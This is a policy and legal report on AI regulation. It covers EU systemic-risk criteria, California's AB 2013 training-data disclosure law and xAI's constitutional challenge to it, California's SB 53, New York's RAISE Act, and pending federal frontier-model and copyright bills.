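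If a model suffered an outage or a successful cyberattack, or if its provider suddenly withdrew it, products built on it would stop working or become unsafe at the same time, even if unrelated businesses sold them.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk partly covers this worry. It includes significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's "reach" and can spread through the "value chain", meaning the companies and users that depend on the model. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a model can lack even when many businesses depend on it. For example, a cheap, unremarkable model that handles refunds for thousands of shops could cause a great deal of trouble without having such capabilities.

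Annex XIII comes closest to measuring dependence. It presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Recital 111 also treats reach as a separate ground for finding systemic risk. It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a popular but mediocre model on that ground alone, because the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high capability.

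The criterion of 10,000 business users measures the size of one model's customer base, not market concentration. Fifty competing models could each have 10,000 business users in a healthy market. If 5,000 banks all relied on one model, it would not meet the criterion, though its failure could do far more harm than the failure of any one of the fifty. The criterion may also miss indirect users. An accounting program with 200,000 business customers might count as a single registered user of the model inside it.

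The EU's code of practice, which most leading providers use to show that they comply, focuses on other dangers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, so a provider could examine what would happen if its service failed. But it would see only its own customers, and would not know which of them had a backup or whether the backup ran on a similar model.

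Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes using reach as a measure of systemic risk in its own right. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the researchers acknowledge drawbacks: the change could bring more providers under regulation, and regulators would need expertise in social harms such as bias and misinformation. To address dependence, regulators would also need to know how many customers could switch to an alternative.

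Having several suppliers may protect customers less than it seems to. Models trained on much the same web pages can make the same mistakes, and a model distilled from another can inherit its flaws. A hospital choosing a backup model could use the public summary to check whether the backup had learned from the first model's outputs, because providers must name any released model they used to generate training data. The list of large public datasets would be less useful, since so many developers start from Common Crawl.

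The duties in Article 55 can make a widely used model less likely to fail, but they don't reduce the number of organisations affected if it does. To limit that number, customers would need tested backups and the ability to move their work between models, and the Act requires neither from providers in this tier.

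## California's training-data law and xAI's lawsuit

California requires less detail about training data than the EU but applies its rule to many more developers. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, lists twelve topics that a developer must cover in a public summary. The legislature did not specify how detailed the summary must be. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the law took effect. Its case is one of the first to test whether an American state can require AI developers to publish this information.

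### Who must publish, and what

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of AI systems that can generate content such as text, images or audio to post documentation about the training data on their websites if Californians can use the system, whether or not they charge for it. It defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public. Developers must post documentation again before they release an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through fine-tuning.

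The duty applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including ones that few people still use. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to document them, while the EU gave providers of older models until August 2027. California's law also defines "train" to include testing and validating a model.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for defence or national security that are available only to a federal entity. A hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so a hospital that builds a note-taking assistant for its own doctors does not have to publish anything.

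Everyone else must publish a "high-level summary" that covers at least the twelve topics below. The right-hand column gives invented answers that are about as short as a developer could plausibly try.

| Topic | A very short answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public websites, licensed archives and our users |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | They improve its general abilities |
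| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges if preferred | Over a trillion tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images and computer code |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes, some |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | We licensed some |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
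| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Yes, to remove duplicates |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | From 2019; collection continues |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | January 2025 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

These answers come to fewer than 60 words, and a rival would learn almost nothing from them. But a developer could also read the law as requiring separate answers for each dataset. A developer with 500 datasets would then have to write 6,000 answers instead of twelve. No court has decided which reading is right.

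A full answer under California's law could reveal more than the EU template does on a few topics. A developer that listed the owners of its datasets would have to name the publishers it has licences with, whereas in the EU it only has to tick a box. However, the law requires "sources or owners", so a developer can probably describe the sources and leave out the owners. California also requires the dates on which a developer first used its datasets, which the EU does not. Those dates might help a rival work out what material was added before a model improved. California doesn't require a list of scraped domains.

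*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have posted disclosures. CAIDP supports the law and considers both companies to be working to comply. xAI posted a document on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and its lawyers describe it as a limited disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. They cite a document whose title, "xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", does not mention training data.

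Even a careful summary may not show whether a particular work was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that Grok learned from her drawings. She might learn from the summary where a dataset came from and when it was collected, then check whether her drawings were available there at the time. But the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so she would still have to guess whether the dataset included her drawings.

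### Enforcement without a penalty clause

AB 2013 sets no fine and names no enforcer. LawAI, an AI law research institute, expects the state's attorney general to enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. When LawAI wrote its analysis, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be or begun enforcement.

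A developer that publishes a vague summary therefore faces less risk in California than in the EU, where the AI Office can fine it. But California has no template like the EU's, so developers have to guess what the attorney general would accept.

### Small developers

The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so a student who puts a fine-tuned poetry generator online has the same duty as OpenAI. *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, a guide by the law firm Alston & Bird, says the law might cover shopping assistants, customer-support chatbots and virtual try-on features.

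Suppose an online shoe shop fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 customer emails and puts the result on its website. If the fine-tuning materially changes how the model performs, the shop is a developer and must disclose that it trained on personal information. The law is less clear about whether the shop must also describe the original model's training data, which it may know nothing about. One clause refers to data "used by the developer", which suggests that the shop only has to describe the emails. The next clause refers to datasets used in "the development" of the system, which could include the original model's training data too.

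For a firm with one or two datasets, the summary might take an afternoon. The work grows with the number of datasets and past versions, and the leading developers have the most of both. But a start-up could struggle with the duty to publish again after each material change. If it releases a new version every week, it has to decide each time whether the change was material, probably without a lawyer on staff.

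A threshold would have spared newcomers this work and let them read larger rivals' summaries without publishing their own. California gives small firms none of that advantage, while the EU gives them some through its concession on scraped domains.

AB 2013 is still far easier to comply with than AB 412, a California bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. AB 2013 only requires developers to disclose whether their data includes any protected material. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information AB 412 would require often does not exist.

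### xAI's request to block the law

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped him from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

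California had argued that xAI could not sue because it faced no real threat of enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal disagreed because xAI had published only a limited disclosure, clearly wanted to publish nothing more, and the state would not promise not to enforce the law against it. The threat could be credible even though the law has no penalty of its own.

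### The claim that California is taking trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. AB 2013 provides no compensation and, as LawAI notes, has no exception for trade secrets.

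In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. For example, it says many developers might copy the websites of federal and state courts, but one that also used Justia, a free legal site, might get material that its rivals lack. xAI argues that if it revealed its sources, competitors "would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing".

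That is very close to the competition argument for disclosure, although xAI presents it as an injury. It is a prediction by an interested party, supported by declarations that xAI submitted. But a company that has built leading models apparently believes that knowing a rival's sources is valuable, at least if the summary is detailed. The law also covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so xAI could read their summaries. Because xAI started later than most of its rivals, it might learn more from their summaries than they would from its own.

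xAI offers two routes to a taking. One is that disclosure is automatically a taking, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret and publication destroys it. The other is a balancing test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case, in which judges consider the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of what the government did.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the automatic rule more narrowly. It says the relevant question for trade secrets is whether a regulation eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of the property. The result may then depend on whether the property is the datasets or the secret of where they came from. Publishing the sources would make the secret worthless, but the datasets would keep most of their value because xAI could still train on them.

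On expectations, xAI argues that it began building models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and that it relied on state and federal trade-secret protection. This argument is stronger for its earlier models than for its later ones. In *Monsanto*, the company had a strong claim only for data it had submitted while federal law promised confidentiality. After Congress changed the law, Monsanto knew the risk of submitting data. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it could have known that disclosure would be required.

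xAI also denies that the law serves a public purpose, because the main beneficiaries would be its competitors. California would therefore take a risk if it defended AB 2013 as a way to help rivals catch up. The risk may be smaller than it looks, though. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted that letting other companies use a firm's pesticide data could serve the public by lowering a barrier to entry. The firm might still be owed money, and the federal scheme, unlike AB 2013, included a way for it to be paid.

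The law's defenders reply that the summary does not reveal anything so valuable. Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), an outside filing meant to help the court decide the case. The brief points out that developers do not have to hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms, and adds that xAI has already published a disclosure and is still in business.

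Bernal did not need to choose between these theories because xAI had not shown that it had any particular trade secret, though he accepted that a dataset could be one in principle. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It argued that the differences matter, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique, notably larger or smaller than other companies', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

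Courts can keep evidence confidential when a company has to describe its secrets in order to protect them, and xAI's own lawyers cite orders protecting training data in other AI lawsuits. If xAI uses a source that nobody else has thought of, it can tell the judge without telling OpenAI, and Bernal's decision leaves it free to do so later in the case.

### The claim that California is compelling speech

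The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, even when the required speech is purely factual. Governments still require many factual disclosures, such as the ingredients of food and the side effects of drugs. American courts decide whether such requirements are constitutional by applying one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

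| Test | What the state must show | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI wants this test |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | California argued for it in the district court, and Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* (the most lenient) | The law requires only factual and uncontroversial statements, relates reasonably to a substantial interest, and is not unduly burdensome | California wants this test on appeal |

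xAI argues for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of what it must publish. It also accuses California of discriminating between viewpoints, since the law exempts systems for security, aviation and defence but not, for example, for creative writing. In its view, the state wants to expose "biased" datasets in order to influence what models say.

xAI argues that the law would fail even a milder legal test because consumers care how well a model performs and cannot learn this from a description of its data. xAI already publishes "model cards" that report test results, including tests for political bias.

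California answered that the law regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection, and that it helps people make informed choices about the AI systems they buy and use. Bernal largely agreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

He first noted, in xAI's favour, that in *Stolfi*, an earlier case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California) had distinguished between reporting information to the government and disclosing it directly to the public. Requirements to disclose information directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the disclosure is commercial speech. A law that makes companies inform only a regulator may therefore be easier to defend, but it would not give rivals the information.

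Bernal then found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they may use. He wrote that a consumer might want to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical or scientific data, and he saw nothing political in that. The phrase xAI had quoted about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself.

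He also doubted that the information would be useless, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could evaluate a model by reading about its datasets. He was right to reject such a broad claim. A buyer may learn more about performance from test results, but those results do not show whether a developer trained on personal information or copyrighted books.

xAI came closest to winning when Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test. He thought xAI might still prove that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that a narrower law could achieve California's aim. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial enough interest. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of success, which was not enough for a preliminary injunction.

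The judge may have held California to too strict a standard. He was inclined to think that the disclosures would meet the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, but he did not rely on it because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. LawAI describes his review as more searching than the review courts have traditionally applied to regulatory disclosure laws.

### The claim that the law is too vague

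A law must give people fair notice of what it requires, and xAI argues that California's does not. It complains that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", or specify the length of a "high-level summary", which could be "100 words or 100 pages". xAI also asks whether "yes" is a sufficient answer on copyright, and whether it can simply say that a dataset makes its models more effective or must explain how much it values each one. It adds that it could cover all twelve topics and still break the law, because they are only a minimum.

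xAI also points to an inconsistency in the law's wording, which refers in one part to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development". According to xAI, developers use far more datasets in development than in training, so the summary could be much longer if it has to cover development.

Bernal found most of these arguments unpersuasive. xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list. Ninth Circuit precedent allows standards with no list of factors, so an incomplete list is probably clear enough. He left the difference between "train" and "development" for later, when he would have evidence on how the industry uses those terms. He also declined to decide whether developers, such as a shoe shop with a fine-tuned chatbot, must describe the data behind systems they license from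 others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

xAI's claims about vagueness and trade secrets pull against each other. If a few general sentences satisfy the law, xAI has little to fear for its secrets. In its own motion it objects to several of the topics only to the extent that they require more than "yes" or "no". Its claim for compensation depends on a demanding reading of the law that California has not formally adopted. The state could weaken that claim by announcing that short answers are enough, but the summaries would then be of little use to consumers or to competitors.

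### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026. In its opening brief in May it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

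On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to describe its data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that this reasoning would undermine most product labels, because a tobacco company has no economic motive to print a health warning either. They compare the summary to a list of ingredients, and note that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison when discussing trade secrets at the February hearing.

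The group also defends the use of *Zauderer*. In a 2019 case about mobile phones, *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the Ninth Circuit held that this lenient test is not limited to preventing deception. If the judges follow that decision, California's position will be stronger than it was in Bernal's court.

xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Those companies had to reveal their opinions on contested subjects such as hate speech. Most of AB 2013's topics are purely factual, but xAI objects to having to explain how its datasets further the "intended purpose" of its model and why it cleaned them. Its opponents answer that nobody finds data cleaning controversial. That is true of removing duplicates. A developer that removed religious or political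 material might find its reasons harder to state neutrally.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another brief supporting California, filed on 22 July. The institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that AI developers control access to information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can disrupt these "information monopolies". It wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products circulate. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute asks the Ninth Circuit to uphold Bernal's decision on the First Amendment claim.

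A developer can hold an information monopoly in this sense whatever its market share. xAI controls what the public knows about Grok as fully as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, which has far more users. Fifty developers competing fiercely would hold fifty information monopolies if they all kept their data secret. The institute's argument is about users as consumers and citizens, and it could be correct even if disclosure never helped any new developer.

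Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology do mention market power, describing "significant consolidation" in an industry with "nearly unfathomable barriers to entry", but they use this to argue that buyers know much less than sellers and need the state's help. Open Markets Institute (2026), an anti-monopoly group, also joined a brief for California. Outside briefs for xAI are harder to find, though drugmakers are making arguments similar to xAI's in another case.

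That case is the drug-price dispute *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report price information to the state, which can publish even their trade secrets if it considers publication to be in the public interest. According to PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the law. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the need to correct "information asymmetries" as a sufficient reason for the law. It also held that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot reasonably expect to keep such secrets.

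PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review both holdings (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion. They do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term, so Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, takes the request as a sign that they are considering the case.

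A win for the drugmakers would remove one of the decisions Bernal relied on for the speech claim, but older Ninth Circuit cases such as *CTIA* would still support California. *Stolfi* already helps California less on the trade-secret claim. AI developers face far fewer rules than drug companies, and faced even fewer when xAI began training Grok in 2023, so xAI can argue that its industry was not highly regulated.

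Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could also threaten laws unrelated to training data, such as other states' AI disclosure laws and perhaps disclosure rules in other industries. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage. Supporters of California's law told Transformer they think xAI will probably lose.

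On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, apparently at oral argument. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, so California can still enforce the law. If the court rules for California, the case will go back to Bernal, and xAI can try again with evidence about its own datasets.

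## US frontier-model laws and federal bills

American lawmakers treat training data and the possible dangers of finished models as separate subjects. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to describe their training data. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of "frontier models", the most capable ones, to publish safety information but nothing about where their training data came from. Congress has been considering bills on both subjects but has passed none.

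### The 2023 executive order

President Biden introduced a compute threshold in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Whether a company had to report could therefore depend on the type of data it used, but it did not have to list its data sources. The reports went only to the government, so rivals would have learned nothing from them.

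President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress did not replace the reporting duty. State laws and later federal bills used the same 10^26 figure, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

### What California's SB 53 makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

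Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they assess and reduce such risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

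None of this concerns the sources of training data. A developer could comply fully without revealing whether it trained on Wikipedia or on hospital records. A developer that filters out material on nerve agents as a precaution might describe the filter in its framework, but that would tell readers little about the data it did use.

Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's approach, in which developers disclose similar information to regulators. This is right about safety documents but not about training data, for which the EU requires a public document and SB 53 requires no document at all.

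The legislature had a reason to leave training data out of SB 53, since AB 2013 was already law. The official digest of SB 53, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, describes the duty to post training-data documentation as existing law before setting out what the bill adds. The two laws don't fit together well, though. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 singles out the largest developers, but lawmakers did not use it to get fuller information about those developers' training data.

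SB 53 does address concentration in one way unrelated to disclosure. It provides for a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A university team could use the cluster instead of renting chips from a cloud company that builds competing models. How much that helps will depend on how much computing power the state pays for.

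### Compute or company size

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier-model bill and asked three academics to advise California on regulating AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any particular bill. They argue that more transparency can improve accountability, public trust and competition, and they name four areas where outsiders know too little: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of models in use. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report, covers safety practices, testing and, through its incident reports, some of the effects, but it does not cover data acquisition.

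Bommasani and colleagues say lawmakers should set thresholds by first deciding what they want to achieve and then choosing a measure that suits that goal, such as training compute or the number of users. They consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to adjust a threshold's value and replace a measure that stops working.

That principle helps explain why California's SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies it covers and revenue to decide how much they must do. Company size is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a team of 50 people could build a dangerous model and a large supermarket chain probably won't. Compute is a better guide to that risk, despite its technical faults, while revenue is a better guide to how much paperwork a company can afford.

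| Rule | Training compute | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, original version | 10^26 | Computing costs above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, final version | 10^26 | Same as California's |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | "Large": revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months |

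The choice of financial test can leave the developer of the world's most capable model with the lightest duties. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, spends $3 billion of it on AI and trains the most capable model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but has earned only $20 million so far. In California it would have to publish the short transparency report but no framework. It would not count as "large" under the July text of the FRONTIER Act either, because a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

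California's legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the Assembly committee, they raised it to $500 million in response to opponents of the bill. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes spare fast-growing newcomers some expense, which is good for competition, but they also reduce scrutiny of companies that may already be close to the frontier.

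Under New York's original cost test, whether the law covered a model would have depended partly on the price of computing. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, so New York's two tests would have covered much the same models. If the price halved, the same run would cost $55 million and fall outside the law, even though the model was just as capable.

None of these measures was designed to detect concentration of AI capability, and a company could meet every test in the table even if it had a dozen equally capable rivals.

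The American thresholds are also harder to extend to more models than the EU's. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute, the official could not extend the law to cover those models.

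### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

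The amendments aligned New York's law with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped the $100 million cost test and adopted California's two groups of developers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on managing risk, and report safety incidents. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. As in California, developers do not have to say what data they trained on.

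New York differs more in who enforces the law. Its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, gets broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. The department could perhaps use this power to ask about data that makes a model dangerous, such as research on viruses. A general rule on training sources would be much harder to justify under a law about catastrophic risk.

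### Federal bills on training data

Three bills in Congress concern training data, and two of them are essentially copyright bills. Under the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, a copyright holder who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could get a subpoena from a federal court. The developer would then have to hand over records identifying which of her works it used. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise.

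With a subpoena of this kind, the photographer who cannot find her website in an EU summary would get a definite answer about her own pictures instead of having to guess from a list of domains. But only she would receive that answer. A start-up would learn nothing about a rival's data unless it owned some of that data.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act on 10 February 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill would require companies to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, disclosing the copyrighted works they use to train generative models. This requirement is close to the itemised list that the European Parliament wants and raises the same difficulty, since a complete public list would reveal much of a developer's mix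 of sources.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act comes closest to the EU's rule. As first introduced in December 2023, it would have had the FTC decide what developers must disclose about their training data and methods, some of it to the public and some to the agency. It would have covered models with many users regardless of training compute, which is a better criterion than compute if the aim is to inform the public. But the result would depend heavily on the FTC, whose current chair is suspicious of new AI regulation.

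Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was one of that bill's original sponsors. He is now also a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, a proposal on frontier safety, so even a legislator interested in both subjects has put them in separate bills.

### Federal bills on frontier models

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three main federal proposals on frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

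Under the July text, every developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a transparency report much like the one California requires and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and send the official regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Breaches could cost $1 million a day.

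The transparency report has eleven required items, and training data is not one of them. Auditors could see any records reasonably necessary for their work, which might include records of how a developer filtered its data. But their job would be to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, and the developer could require them to keep what they saw confidential.

Lawmakers could copy the July text's treatment of trade secrets in a training-data law. A developer could redact a trade secret from a public document if it explained what kind of information was missing and why. It would then send the complete version to the Commerce Department. This rule would answer much of xAI's complaint that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. It would also remove from the public version the details rivals would most like to see.

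The bill's registration requirement might give competition agencies their most useful information. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, and privately held ones would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the past five years. The FTC had to use its compulsory powers to study the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Registration would routinely give the government some of the same information, though the bill does not make clear whether the owners' names would become public.

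Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. The approval requirement could protect established companies, since they can keep selling older models while they wait, but a newcomer may have no other model to sell.

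The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Beyer, Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

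The draft would also let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models improve or on the "inputs" to development, which could conceivably include data as well as compute. Restricting inputs would go well beyond disclosure and might slow the leading developers enough for others to catch up. However, the purpose of the power is safety, and other developers would not learn what the inputs were.

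| Bill | Who would disclose | What | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Developers that receive a subpoena | Which of a copyright holder's works they used | That copyright holder | Introduced |
| CLEAR Act | Companies that train generative models | Copyrighted works used in training | Register of Copyrights | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Developers of widely used models | Training data and methods | The public and the FTC | First introduced in 2023; not law |
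| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP (July text) | Safety reports, incidents, audits | The public and the Commerce Department | July text in committee; revised version released |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Results of safety testing | Independent testers and a Commerce Department regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incidents, access for evaluators | Government evaluators and the Commerce Department | Discussion draft |

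House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether federal policy will override state laws

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states.

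Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. xAI argues that California's AB 2013 does this. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would strengthen the administration's case against state disclosure laws, while a ruling for California would make that case much harder to bring in the western states the court covers.

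The order's competition argument is that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford lawyers in every state. This is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because few start-ups train models with 10^26 FLOP and New York deliberately copied California's definitions. It applies better to AB 2013, which has no threshold. If ten states each adopted a different list of topics, a company with five employees would have to write ten summaries of the same data.

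Critics also argue that states are regulating beyond their borders. In a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the signatories object that the RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. They say this in effect makes New York a national regulator and raises concerns under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states.

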